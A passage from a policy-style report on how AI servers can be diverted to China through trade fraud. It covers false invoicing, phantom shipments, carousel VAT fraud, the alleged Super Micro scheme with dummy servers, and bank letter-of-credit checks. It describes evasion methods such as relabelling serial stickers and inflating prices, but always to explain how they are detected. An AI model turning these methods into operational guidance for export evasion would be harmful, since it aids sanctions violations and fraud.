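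Outside China, such large premiums probably make it harder for a launderer to excuse an inflated price. Suppose a Malaysian company charged $1.1 million in June for a server that cost $400,000 in the United States. It could defend the price by pointing to what buyers in Shenzhen were paying, but that would raise the question of whether the server was going there. A very high resale price can therefore be evidence of diversion even if the buyer paid exactly the invoiced price.

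### False prices in the electronics trade

Criminals have misinvoiced electronics on a large scale, although the documented cases involve small devices and components rather than AI servers. FATF and Egmont Group describe an Australian investigation into money from drug sales in North America. The money went to banks in South-East Asia and then through many Australian accounts, which had handled more than AUD 500 million since 2014. The network used part of the money to buy small, expensive electronic devices, which it exported to South-East Asia and the Middle East at understated values, so the companies that received them got more value than the customs papers showed. Australian officers became suspicious when the export and import declarations didn't match.

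#### The Hong Kong round trip

The best-documented case of false trade in electronics took place between mainland China and Hong Kong around 2013. China restricted investment money crossing the mainland's border but allowed companies to receive payment for exports. Interest rates were higher on the mainland than in Hong Kong, and the yuan was rising. Companies could therefore profit by borrowing dollars in Hong Kong and bringing them to the mainland disguised as payment for goods.

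Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Currency Carry Trade by Trucks*, give an example that uses integrated circuits:

1. A Hong Kong company borrows $1 million for three months at an annual rate of 1.2%, saying that it needs to pay for imports.
2. Its partner in mainland China sends it the circuits by truck and receives the $1 million. The partner changes the money into 6.5 million yuan and invests it at 5% a year.
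3. Three months later the partner has 6.58 million yuan. If the exchange rate has moved from 6.5 to 6.4 yuan per dollar, this is worth $1.028 million.
4. The partner buys the circuits back for $1.003 million, which covers the Hong Kong company's loan and interest.

The two companies have made $25,000, a return equivalent to 10% a year on borrowed money. The circuits may really be worth $1 million, so this version doesn't require a false price. But if the companies inflate the price or repeat the trip, they can move more money with the same goods. In April 2013 a truck carried one batch of electronic products across the border 54 times in 11 days, and customs recorded a new shipment each time, according to IndustryWeek's *Exports from China Slow Sharply in May*.

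The Shenzhen trader in ChinaFile's article described how to set up such a business with two shell companies, one in Hong Kong and one in a special customs area in Shenzhen. Returns could reach 20%. Traders usually replaced their shell companies every two years to avoid attention. Another source said goods worth 50 million yuan could create the appearance of several billion yuan in trade.

Integrated circuits suited this business because a truckload of them is worth a lot. Liu, Tang and colleagues found that when the profits from moving money rose, so did China's imports of its own goods, especially goods that were valuable for their weight. Their highest category was products worth more than $500 per kilogram, which would include an H200 server at $1,270 or more per kilogram.

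The effect on China's trade figures was large. From January to April 2013, exports of integrated circuits rose 291% to $41.5 billion, according to industry ministry figures in Marbridge Consulting's *MIIT* (2013). Exports of all information technology products to Hong Kong rose 94%, while those to the United States rose 6%. Hong Kong accounted for about $44 billion of the $56 billion increase in China's technology exports.

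#### How much of the trade was false

China's commerce ministry estimated that false invoices added $75 billion to recorded trade from January to April, according to Reuters' *China estimates fake trade invoicing at 75 billion in 1st quarter*, which cited a Chinese newspaper's account of an internal document. That was nearly 6% of China's $1.33 trillion in total trade. The ministry looked at special customs zones, where trade grew 130% in those four months but only 19% in May, after the authorities tightened their checks. It assumed that honest trade had grown at the May rate all along. The estimate would be too high if the checks also delayed honest shipments in May.

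Brian LeBlanc of Global Financial Integrity, a research organisation in Washington, estimated much larger totals in *Illicit Trade Invoicing Fuels China's Currency, Housing Speculation*. LeBlanc compared China's recorded exports to Hong Kong with Hong Kong's recorded imports from China, and treated the whole gap as smuggled money. The gap was $101 billion in 2012 and $400 billion in total since 2006.

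LeBlanc's totals are probably too high. IBTimes UK reported that Hong Kong's statistics office said the two sets of figures cannot be directly compared because it calculates trade differently. *Faking Trade for Capital Control Evasion* (Liu, Sheng and Wang, 2020) instead measured how the gap changed when yuan exchange rates in Hong Kong and on the mainland moved apart, which made false trade more profitable. It attributed about $7.2 billion, or 27%, of the December 2015 gap to this kind of false trade. This method would miss false trade with other motives, and neither method would detect a round trip that both customs services recorded at the same false price.

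Liu, Sheng and Wang also tested declared values for signs of invented numbers, and electrical equipment was among the goods that failed. They suggest such goods usually have no standard price, so customs officers have trouble telling whether a declared value is false. This is less of a problem for new AI servers, because only a few manufacturers make them and each knows what it charged.

#### What the authorities did

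Chinese officials at first played down the problem. SHINE's *SAFE to eye closely flow of trade funds* quoted a customs spokesman as saying that false declarations existed but were "definitely not mainstream". On 6 May 2013 the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE), China's currency regulator, issued new rules, described in China Briefing's *China Strengthens Supervision on Foreign Exchange Capital Inflows*. SAFE would warn any company whose payments did not match its movements of goods and give it ten working days to explain. A company that did not explain in time faced closer supervision and restrictions on its foreign currency dealings until its figures had been normal for three months in a row.

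Growth in recorded exports to Hong Kong fell almost immediately, from 57.2% in April (reported by MarketPulse) to 7.7% in May. Growth in China's total exports fell from 14.7% to 1%. Weak demand abroad explains some of the slowdown, but it can hardly explain such a sudden drop in export growth to Hong Kong.

Banks had helped the false trade grow. According to ChinaFile's article, the central bank's Shenzhen branch had set local banks monthly targets for settling trade in yuan and publicly ranked their results. In *Improving Foreign Exchange Administration for Trade Financing* (December 2013), SAFE told banks to verify that the trade they financed was real and threatened to punish those that didn't.

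LeBlanc cites an early official count of 1,076 false export reports by 112 companies, worth about $2.5 billion. According to Legal Business Online, SAFE had found nearly $10 billion in false trade by September 2014, and 15 of the cases might be criminal. That total is less than a seventh of the commerce ministry's estimate for four months of 2013. In June 2014 China was still recording $1.31 of exports to Hong Kong for every $1 of imports from China that Hong Kong recorded, although SAFE said it had eliminated the practice.

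By 2016 money was flowing out of China instead. Investors expected the yuan to fall, and companies could move money abroad by overstating the price of imports. China's recorded imports from Hong Kong more than doubled in May 2016 to about $2.4 billion, while its total imports rose only 5.1% in yuan terms, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's False Trade Data May Play Policy Role*.

A mainland company buying restricted servers abroad would also need to move money out. The $40 million for 100 servers would have been less than 2% of that month's recorded imports from Hong Kong, too little to notice in national statistics. To find it, investigators would have to compare individual companies' payments with their shipments, as SAFE began doing in 2013.

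## Phantom shipments, repeated invoices and dummy equipment

Even if the description and the unit price are both true, the parties to a sale can move value by lying about how many goods they shipped. The calculation resembles the one for a false price:

value moved = (invoiced quantity − shipped quantity) × true price

In a phantom shipment, the seller ships nothing, so the whole payment transfers value. The parties can also ship goods once and invoice for them several times.

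The table uses 100 servers with B300 accelerators at the June 2026 price of $400,000 each.

| Technique | Servers invoiced | Servers shipped | Buyer pays | Value moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short shipping | 100 | 75 | $40 million | $10 million to the seller |
| Over-shipping | 100 | 125 | $40 million | $10 million to the buyer |
| Phantom shipment | 100 | 0 | $40 million | $40 million to the seller |
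| Multiple invoicing | 100, on three separate invoices | 100, once | $120 million | $80 million to the seller |

### What each technique leaves behind

With short shipping, the invoice, payment and customs declaration can all be for 100 servers when only 75 are sent. The carrier's record is harder to falsify because airlines weigh cargo to set their charges and balance the aircraft. If each packed server weighs 170 kg, like Nvidia's H200 model, 100 of them would weigh 17 tonnes, but the airline would record only 12.75 tonnes.

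Over-shipping makes the consignment too heavy for its invoice, at 21.25 tonnes. It is the only technique in the table that gives the buyer extra hardware, in this case 25 servers that appear on no invoice. But the manufacturer knows the serial numbers of all 125 servers, and whoever supplied the extra 25 will want the $10 million that was not invoiced.

A phantom shipment leaves an invoice, a payment and often a transport document, either forged or copied from an earlier delivery. In an example from FATF and the Egmont Group, the papers come from real shipments of cosmetics. Real shipments can also show criminals how closely customs officers check. An investigator can identify the airline from the waybill number and ask it to check its own records for the cargo.

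Multiple invoicing can be harder to spot because every document may be genuine. According to FATF and Egmont Group, criminals present the same documents to several banks, so each bank sees only one shipment and one payment. To detect this, someone has to compare the banks' files and find the same waybill number in more than one of them. Registries that detect duplicate invoices are meant to make this comparison.

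The importer and exporter have to collude, as they do with a false price, so they are more likely to be resellers or companies with the same owner than a server manufacturer and its customer.

### What a phantom shipment can do for a hardware buyer

A covert buyer that pays $40 million for a phantom shipment receives no servers, so the technique can only help with some other part of the purchase.

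A phantom shipment could move money out of mainland China to buy servers. A manufacturer there might pay a Hong Kong affiliate $40 million for machine parts that never arrive, and the affiliate might then buy 100 servers. The manufacturer's bank would see a payment for imports, but Chinese customs would have no record of a matching arrival. China's currency regulator began looking for this kind of gap in 2013. As with false prices, the affiliate would still have to make a second payment for the servers.

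A phantom shipment could also create a false record that equipment went to an approved place. Suppose the papers for the 32 servers in the Norwegian example show a delivery to Oslo, but the crates go to another country, where the servers are put to work. Norwegian customs would have no import declaration, and the data centre's electricity use would not rise. An inspector who asked to see the machines would also expose the false record, unless the company had something to show in their place.

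### Carousel fraud

The closest precedent for large-scale fraud with small, costly electronics is carousel fraud, in which criminals steal value-added tax (VAT) by trading goods in a circle. In Britain in the 2000s, they favoured mobile phones and computer chips. These goods were worth a lot for their size, and a wholesaler could plausibly buy and resell a large batch within a day.

The fraud exploits a gap in how the European Union taxes trade between its members. A company that sells goods to a business in another member state charges no VAT. The buyer accounts for the tax at home, charges VAT when it resells the goods there, and owes that VAT to the government. A company that later exports the goods also charges no VAT, but it can reclaim the VAT it paid its supplier.

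#### A worked example

Suppose a Dutch company sells a batch of chips to a French importer, and the chips pass through two more French companies before they return to the Netherlands. The French VAT rate is 20%.

| Sale | Price before VAT | VAT charged | What happens to the tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch company to importer | €1,000,000 | None | Nothing to pay at the border |
| Importer to wholesaler | €950,000 | €190,000 | The importer keeps it and disappears |
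| Wholesaler to exporter | €960,000 | €192,000 | The wholesaler deducts €190,000 and pays €2,000 |
| Exporter to Dutch company | €1,000,000 | None | The exporter reclaims €192,000 |

The French treasury has received €2,000 and paid out €192,000, a loss of €190,000. The importer keeps €140,000 of that, because it sold the chips at a €50,000 loss. The wholesaler makes €10,000 and the exporter €40,000. The Dutch company has its chips back and has broken even, so the group can send the same batch round again, and ten circuits would cost France €1.9 million.

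Investigators call the importer a missing trader. The wholesaler separates the importer from the exporter and may not know about the fraud. The chips can be real, but if every company in the circle is complicit, carousel fraud can also use phantom shipments, with each company passing on an invoice and a warehouse receipt for goods that nobody has seen.

Launderers can use the same circle. In a case that Europol supplied to FATF and the Egmont Group, Italians living in Spain spent criminal cash on luxury cars in Germany. They then created false sales and purchase records to build VAT chains, which disguised the original money and produced more. They also persuaded an honest Italian supplier to deliver large numbers of cars every year. In 2017 investigators identified assets worth €8 million.

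#### Scale

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, estimated that the fraud cost it between £2 billion and £3 billion in the year to March 2006. The false trade also distorted national statistics. Exporters recorded their sales to claim refunds, but missing traders didn't record their imports, so statisticians had to add billions of pounds to the import figures.

Europol has estimated that this type of fraud causes losses of about €60 billion a year across the EU, counting all goods and services, though nobody can measure it precisely. In November 2022 the European Public Prosecutor's Office announced an investigation into a network trading phones, tablets and other electronics, with estimated losses of €2.2 billion.

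#### What worked against it

The most direct remedy changes who owes the tax. In June 2007, Britain introduced a "reverse charge" for wholesale sales of phones and computer chips, under which the seller charges no VAT and the buyer accounts for it. In the example, the importer would never receive the €190,000, and the exporter would have no €192,000 to reclaim. The authorities would not need to work out which company planned to disappear.

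British officials had also begun to hold back refunds while they checked the whole chain of sales. These checks probably caused much of the sharp fall in suspicious trade in the second half of 2006, since the reverse charge had not yet taken effect. The EU's Court of Justice also helped in July 2006 by ruling in *Kittel* that traders lose their right to a refund if they knew, or should have known, that their purchase was part of a fraud.

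Bank records and the unique numbers of phones were especially useful to investigators. Many of the traders held accounts at First Curaçao International Bank, so that one bank's files showed the money moving in the same circle as the goods. Tax officers also scanned phones in warehouses to find handsets that had passed through before, which counting the boxes would not have revealed because the quantities were always correct.

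Criminals moved to other products, and by 2009 they were running the same fraud with carbon emission permits, which have no physical form. Europol estimated the loss at €5 billion.

AI accelerators would suit VAT carousel fraud. At a 20% rate, a batch of 1,000 H200s at $27,000 each would yield $5.4 million in VAT per circuit. The reverse charge removes the profit from a false sale, so it offers little help against a covert buyer who wants the chips rather than the VAT. Checking serial numbers, another measure used against carousel fraud, is more useful for that purpose.

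### The Super Micro case

In the alleged Super Micro scheme, unlike in a phantom shipment, the buyer paid for real servers, which went to South-East Asia as documented. The record became false when the servers left for China and replicas took their place.

US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026. Wally Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Steven Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty, but the details below come from the indictment and remain allegations against Liaw and Chang.

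#### The route

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told executives at a South-East Asian company ("Company-1" in the indictment) what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

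The $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent in 2024 and 2025 would have bought about 11,000 servers at $227,000 each, the average price in the case against Zheng, Kelly and English, or about 6,250 at $400,000 each. Either number would make Company-1 a very large data-centre operator.

Super Micro's bank had little reason to object, because Company-1 paid for its own orders and public accounts of the charges mention no false price or quantity. The payments passed through banks in New York, but the indictment contains no money laundering count.

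The $510 million of servers allegedly diverted in spring 2025 went to China in about three weeks. In a message quoted in the indictment, Liaw apparently wrote, "Let us run fast before May 13!" Fortune (2026) reported that the message referred to Nvidia's accelerators. The group may have been trying to ship before 15 May, when a US rule requiring licences for chip exports to most countries was due to take effect. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule before it took effect.

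Some of those involved were nervous. In March an executive sent Liaw a news article about chip smuggling and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." In August a broker sent him a Justice Department press release about more arrests. Liaw replied with sobbing-face emojis. Prosecutors say he continued with the scheme.

#### The audits

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, the first in late 2024. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

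The group also staged thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical replicas, at places where Company-1 claimed to keep its purchases. In August 2025, the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reported. Prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers were already in China.

According to the indictment, as quoted by KEYT, one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. The audit file could therefore have contained pictures, a location and a number even if no honest person had inspected a server.

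The count of 2,107 servers should have raised questions, because it was only about a fifth to a third of the total if Company-1 had bought between 6,250 and 11,000. The audit may have covered only one site or certain orders, and some of the servers may not have arrived by August. But in a full check, the auditors would have listed every server sold to Company-1 and asked where each one was, instead of counting those on display.

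The replicas were also stored in a warehouse. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers earns nothing from them in storage, and they lose value every month as newer models come out. Some delay is normal when a building isn't ready, but the customer had thousands of servers still in boxes and was ordering more, which called for an explanation even if all the servers had been genuine.

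#### The government's inspection

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for it by unpacking them, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting them back in Super Micro's boxes. Warm air softens the glue, so a sticker can be moved intact.

Surveillance cameras recorded the work the night before the visit. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant at a law firm that represented Company-1 and answered the inspectors' questions, according to EconoTimes. His answers were consistent with the false machines and labels.

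#### The defendants

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. The plea covers the three conspiracy counts in the March indictment and a fourth, conspiring to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

The terms of Sun's plea agreement were secret at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. EconoTimes later reported that the agreement, dated 12 November, requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun is under home detention in New York, and two accounts at Taiwan's Taishin Bank are frozen. Liaw's court date is 3 May 2027 and Sun's sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, so Sun could testify against Liaw before being sentenced.

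Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board. The export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the counts of conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States carry up to five years each. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say Chang is living in Taiwan.

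Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, argued that the three had also deceived the company. An inquiry led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the scheme. This finding doesn't cover Liaw, who had already resigned. The company dismissed several employees after the inquiry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

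Supermicro's controls are still under investigation. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reported that a grand jury subpoena covers the company's compliance programme as well as the charges against Liaw. The Commerce Department, the US securities regulator and foreign authorities have also sent subpoenas or inquiries.

### Checks on installed equipment

A dummy server with the right label can satisfy an inspector who reads documents, counts boxes or copies numbers from stickers, but it can't run a program. The table shows which checks should catch dummy servers and which should catch a company that shows inspectors real servers, then ships them to China the following week.

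| Check | Dummy servers | Real servers that leave after the visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing invoices, leases and end-user statements | Not caught | Not caught |
| Counting boxes | Not caught | Not caught |
| Reading serial-number stickers | Not caught if someone has moved the stickers | Not caught |
| Switching machines on | Caught | Not caught |
| Reading serial numbers electronically | Caught | Caught only by a repeat check |
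| Checking location remotely | Caught, because a dummy can't reply | Caught when the replies stop or come from too far away |

The Company-1 case is good evidence of what failed. No public account describes anyone using the last three checks on the company, so the judgments about whether they would have worked are based on how the hardware operates.

#### Switching machines on

An inspector doesn't have to start all 2,107 servers. If a fraction *f* of them are dummies and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of missing every dummy is roughly:

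(1 − f)ⁿ

If all the machines are dummies, an inspector can detect the fraud by starting one. If half are dummies, a sample of ten will contain none of them about once in a thousand times. If only 5% are, the inspector needs to test about 60 machines to bring the chance of missing the dummies below 5%. The inspector has to choose which machines to test, because the host could keep a few real ones to show.

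A server with eight H200s needs about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a warehouse may not have enough power to run even a small sample simultaneously, but inspectors can test a few in turn. If the servers are said to be in operation, checking the site's electricity bill is quicker. Running 2,107 such servers at full load would take about 21 megawatts, not counting cooling, while dummies would use almost nothing.

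#### Reading serial numbers electronically

Once the servers are running, software can collect their accelerators' serial numbers over the data centre's network. A purchase of 2,107 servers with eight accelerators each would have 16,856 serial numbers to compare with the manufacturer's sales records. The comparison would also reveal whether a company had shown the same servers at two sites, much as scanning handsets exposed phones that were being traded through a carousel fraud for the second time.

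A list of serial numbers is only as reliable as the computer that sends it, since someone could copy genuine numbers from the sales records. Recent Nvidia data-centre accelerators allow a stronger test because each contains a secret key that the manufacturer installed. The inspector sends a random number, which the chip signs with its key, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Someone who has only copied a serial number can't produce that signature.

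#### Checking location remotely

The same signed reply can show that a chip is within a certain distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a challenge and receives a signed answer five milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

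A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a busy network or an indirect cable can also cause delay. The method can confirm that a server is near its declared address, but not that a server with a slow connection is in China. It also doesn't identify who is using the server, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that can report where its accelerators are. Data-centre operators can choose whether to install it, and a company diverting its servers has a strong reason not to. Honest operators may also object to outside monitoring of machines that hold their customers' data. A supplier can partly solve this problem by making location checks a condition of sale.

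Remote checks would be particularly useful in the Super Micro case because they don't rely on an auditor whom someone could take out for the evening. But they only work on connected servers, and a buyer can always say that the servers are offline because the building isn't finished. A supplier could therefore hold each shipment until the previous one is online. Company-1 placed its orders over two years, so this rule could have let the supplier stop later shipments after the first few hundred servers went missing.

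## Checks when a bank handles the trade documents

Under a letter of credit, a bank can withhold payment until it receives the right documents, although it can't test whether a server works.

Suppose the Norwegian company from the earlier example is a front for a covert buyer. It orders 32 H200 servers from the Dutch reseller at $300,000 each, $9.6 million in total, and pays by letter of credit.

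### A letter of credit from application to payment

Most letters of credit follow ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), usually called UCP 600. ICC recently considered revising these rules and decided to spend 2026 and 2027 clarifying them instead.

#### Application

The Norwegian company tells its bank who the seller is, what it is buying, how much it will pay and which documents the seller must produce. According to the Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT, the bank should compare the request with what it already knows about the customer, including the countries it trades with, the goods it buys and its usual kinds of supplier. If something doesn't fit, the bank can ask questions, turn the customer down or file a suspicious activity report.

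The bank has the most power at this point because it hasn't yet promised to pay. It also has a commercial reason to be careful, since after promising it will have to pay the reseller even if its customer runs out of money. A company like Hao Global, which had been inactive for ten years, would probably have to deposit the full price as security. The bank could then ask where the deposit came from.

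Hao Global would have shown several of the warning signs listed by FATF and the Egmont Group, such as large trades by a recently reactivated company and third parties paying for purchases that the company could not afford. They caution that one indicator may not justify suspicion. The Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT also warn about third parties who put money into the customer's account just in time to cover the credit, but they expect banks to notice this after the transaction, when the goods may already be gone.

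#### Issue

Once the Norwegian bank issues the credit, it can't cancel the credit without the reseller's agreement. It sends the credit to a Dutch bank, which checks that it looks authentic and passes it to the reseller. The Dutch bank can decline the job, but investigating a Norwegian buyer beyond screening the name isn't normally practical.

The wording of the credit determines what the banks will check. Under UCP 600, they ignore any condition that isn't tied to a document, such as a clause saying only that the servers must stay in Norway. The credit could instead require a certificate that the servers are in a named data centre. Unless it also specifies who must issue the certificate and what it must contain, the banks will accept almost any document that appears to serve that purpose. If the credit asks only for an "independent" inspector, anyone except the seller can issue the certificate.

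A certificate from a named inspection firm, with a list of serial numbers, would be much better evidence. However, the firm couldn't write it until the servers had arrived, so the reseller would have to ship $9.6 million of hardware before it could claim payment. While servers are scarce, a reseller can easily find a customer who doesn't ask for such a certificate.

#### Presentation

The reseller has up to 21 days after shipment to present its documents. The invoice must appear to come from the reseller, name the Norwegian company, use the right currency and describe the goods as the credit does. It doesn't need a signature. The air waybill must identify the carrier and show the shipping date and the airports of departure and destination. The shipper can be someone other than the seller, so the servers can come from a builder in Taiwan.

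Because an air waybill doesn't give title to the goods, banks often ask the shipper to name the issuing bank as consignee. The buyer then can't collect the servers until the bank releases them. An investigator who finds a bank's name in the consignee box has to ask the bank who the buyer was.

A reseller can also ask for a transferable credit, which lets it transfer part of the bank's promise to pay to its own supplier. The Taiwanese builder presents an invoice to the bank handling the transfer, and the reseller replaces it with its own, higher invoice. The reseller's name can also replace the buyer's in the builder's copy of the credit. Resellers use this arrangement to protect their margins and customer lists, but as a result the builder may not know who is buying, and the Norwegian bank may not know what the builder charged. The bank that handled the transfer has both invoices, so an investigator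 should start there.

#### Examination

Each bank has up to five banking days to decide, from the documents alone, whether they appear to match the letter of credit. Under Article 5 of UCP 600, banks "deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". Article 34 frees them from responsibility for forged documents and for whether the goods exist.

The details in different documents don't have to be identical, but they mustn't conflict. An invoice for H200 servers is compatible with a waybill for "computer equipment" but not with one for "power adapters". A bank that refuses the documents has to list every discrepancy in a single notice within the five days, or it loses the right to refuse.

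The issuing bank can also ask its customer to waive a discrepancy, and a covert buyer who wants the servers has good reason to agree. The Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT treat advance waivers and missing transport documents as risk indicators.

#### Payment

If the documents comply, the bank must pay. It again screens the names in the payment instructions, including the name of any new bank the reseller wants the money sent to. The Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT say that by this stage the bank can stop the transaction only if it finds a match with a sanctions list or, in some countries, evidence of fraud.

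A bank can't refuse to pay on suspicion alone. In *Kuvera Resources v JPMorgan Chase*, the bank had refused to pay for a cargo of coal because its internal list linked the ship to Syria. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against the bank in 2023 because it hadn't proved that the ship was Syrian-owned. Some banks add clauses to their letters of credit reserving the right to comply with sanctions, but ICC (2022) called these clauses problematic, particularly in irrevocable promises to pay.

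A Norwegian bank that began to suspect diversion during those five days might therefore still have to pay the reseller. But it could report its suspicion and refuse the customer's next application. Losing its bank could be a serious setback for a company that buys servers every few weeks.

### Names, documents and flights

The rules for letters of credit protect trade, and banks add their own checks for crime. The main international guidance is the 2019 edition of the Trade Finance Principles, which the Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT still present as the global standard. Singapore's central bank issued guidance on trade finance in 2015, and Hong Kong's banking association followed in 2016. Singapore's authorities and banks added two papers in 2018, one on trade-based laundering and one on the misuse of companies.

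#### Screening names

Banks use software to compare the names in the documents with lists of sanctioned people and companies. This check would catch a listed Chinese company that ordered accelerators in its own name, but not an unlisted front company. Public accounts don't describe Hao Global, Janford Realtor or Flying Tiger as listed when they placed their orders.

The software also produces many false matches, because companies often have similar names. Screening by country doesn't help much either. Countries used for transit and re-export may not appear on any warning list, as the Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT note, and Norway certainly would not.

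#### Comparing the documents

A bank can detect a false description or quantity by comparing the invoice with the waybill. For example, 32 packed servers should weigh about 5,440 kg, so a waybill for 500 kg would need explaining. FATF and the Egmont Group also suggest looking for payees who aren't the exporter, contracts that resemble internet templates, and documents that another bank has already rejected.

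In the Gatekeeper case, a bank that handled all the documents would have had a good chance of noticing that the export papers were false. Lenovo's invoices listed accelerator baseboards, but the export papers listed adapters from a Colorado company. No bank seems to have had both sets of papers, because Hao Global bought the goods in a domestic sale and the export came later. A letter of credit for the domestic sale would have covered only the delivery from Lenovo's warehouse.

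The comparison also fails if the forwarder has copied a false description from the seller's invoice.

#### Tracking the shipment

The latest guidance on tracking, ICC's *Financial crime risk controls* (July 2026), covers ships. It recommends that banks concentrate on riskier goods and routes. A bank would check the shipping documents as usual and buy outside data on the vessel's movements only if it had a particular reason. ICC also wants every bill of lading to include the ship's permanent identification number, since ships can change their names.

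Servers usually travel by air, so tracking ships' radio signals doesn't help. Air cargo is easier to follow in one respect, because many airlines let anyone with the waybill number look up a consignment's weight, number of packages and latest airport. A bank could confirm in a few minutes, for example, that 5,440 kg of cargo had landed in Oslo, and this check would expose most phantom shipments.

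If a forwarder has combined several customers' cargo, the bank may receive only the forwarder's waybill. UCP 600 permits this if the waybill meets the other requirements. But the airline doesn't recognise the number on it, so the bank has to ask the forwarder for the airline's own waybill number.

A bank can use a waybill to track cargo only until someone collects it. In the Taiwanese case, 50 servers went through Indonesia, and a bank following the original waybill could have seen a successful delivery there. The flight to China would have had a new waybill. An investigator can look for a second consignment of similar weight leaving the same airport soon afterwards, but a bank can't, because it doesn't have the airlines' records.

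### Recognising restricted hardware

Banks struggle to recognise dual-use goods. The Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT say that trade documents rarely describe a product in enough detail, and that banks would need something like a research laboratory to assess every product they finance. They leave it to the buyer and seller to determine whether an export needs a licence.

AI hardware should be easier to spot in trade documents than most dual-use goods. A chemical or a machine tool may have hundreds of legitimate uses and a name that means nothing to a bank clerk. Only a few companies make advanced accelerators, and a bank could set its software to search for "H200", "B300" or "MI325". It could also search for the export-control numbers 3A090 and 4A090, which some sellers print on their invoices.

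A word search would still miss some honest invoices. For example, Super Micro's SYS-821GE-TNHR server is built for eight H100s or H200s, but its model number includes neither name. The bank would also need a list of server models, updated every few months.

Finding the word "H200" doesn't show that a sale is illegal. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the destination and the user, and thousands of companies buy these chips lawfully. Before November 2026, a bank financing servers for Malaysia would often have had no obvious next question to ask. Now it can ask to see the US licence or proof that the buyer's ultimate parent is American. It should ask before it issues the credit, while it can still refuse.

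### Checking the price

Banks have long argued that they can't judge prices. The Wolfsberg Group, ICC and BAFT say that most goods have no public market price, and that a bank doesn't know about volume discounts, quality or the wider relationship between the companies. They expect a bank to ask questions only when a price looks obviously unusual. Banks told FATF and the Egmont Group that they often had only a vague description of the goods, and that some goods had no benchmark price.

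New AI servers avoid some of these problems because their prices are much easier to check than, for example, the price of a container of second-hand clothes. They have model numbers and a known number of accelerators, and news reports and resellers give prices. A bank clerk who has never seen a B300 can find out in an afternoon that a server with eight of them cost about $400,000 in June 2026.

The clerk first has to know that the invoice is for B300 servers. A credit quoted in the ICC Banking Commission's *Consolidated final opinions October 2023* (2023) referred only to "machinery and equipment" and left the details to a numbered contract and quotation. This practice is partly deliberate. ICC's *ISBP 821 Revision Draft 2* (2025) advises against long descriptions because they cause payment delays, and UCP 600 says banks should discourage customers from making the contract part of the credit.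 Those rules don't stop a bank from reading the quotation before agreeing to issue the credit.

The bank must then decide how far a price can be from the benchmark before it asks questions. The wider the tolerance, the more value a launderer can move without attracting attention:

largest unnoticed transfer = tolerance × true price × quantity

For 100 B300 servers worth $40 million, a 50% price tolerance would let someone move up to $20 million through a false price. A 10% tolerance would reduce this to $4 million. The average price per accelerator in Hao Global's two orders differed by only 3%, and a 3% tolerance would allow $1.2 million. But it would also flag any honest buyer whose supplier had added a surcharge, and some customers paid surcharges of 45% in 2026.

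The table shows what a bank would notice in June 2026 with a tolerance of 50%, which is realistic for such an unsettled market.

| Invoiced price per server | Compared with $400,000 | Possible reason | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4,000 | 1% | The seller has described the server as an office computer | Flagged only if the bank knows it is a B300 server |
| $300,000 | 75% | Value moved to the buyer, or fewer extras | Not flagged |
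| $500,000 | 125% | Value moved to the seller, or a surcharge | Not flagged |
| $1.1 million | 275% | Black-market price in China | Flagged |

A price check will therefore usually catch a smuggler's premium but miss the moderate overcharges that launderers might prefer. It is also easy to evade with a false description. If the invoice says "office computer", the bank will compare $4,000 with the price of an office computer and find nothing wrong.

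A large trade bank could check prices better by keeping the prices from its own files. If it had financed five orders for the same server that month, it could compare the sixth with those instead of with a newspaper report. It could also ask for a parts list to account for extra memory or network cards. These checks cost little relative to a $40 million order, but a bank that finances thousands of small shipments of mixed electronics can't do them for each one.

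Price checks don't help if the covert buyer pays the market price. In the Gatekeeper case, Lenovo's prices were consistent and apparently genuine, so both orders would have passed even a perfect price check.

### Registries of financed invoices

Criminals can borrow against the same invoice at several banks, and the banks can't simply show each other their customers' files.

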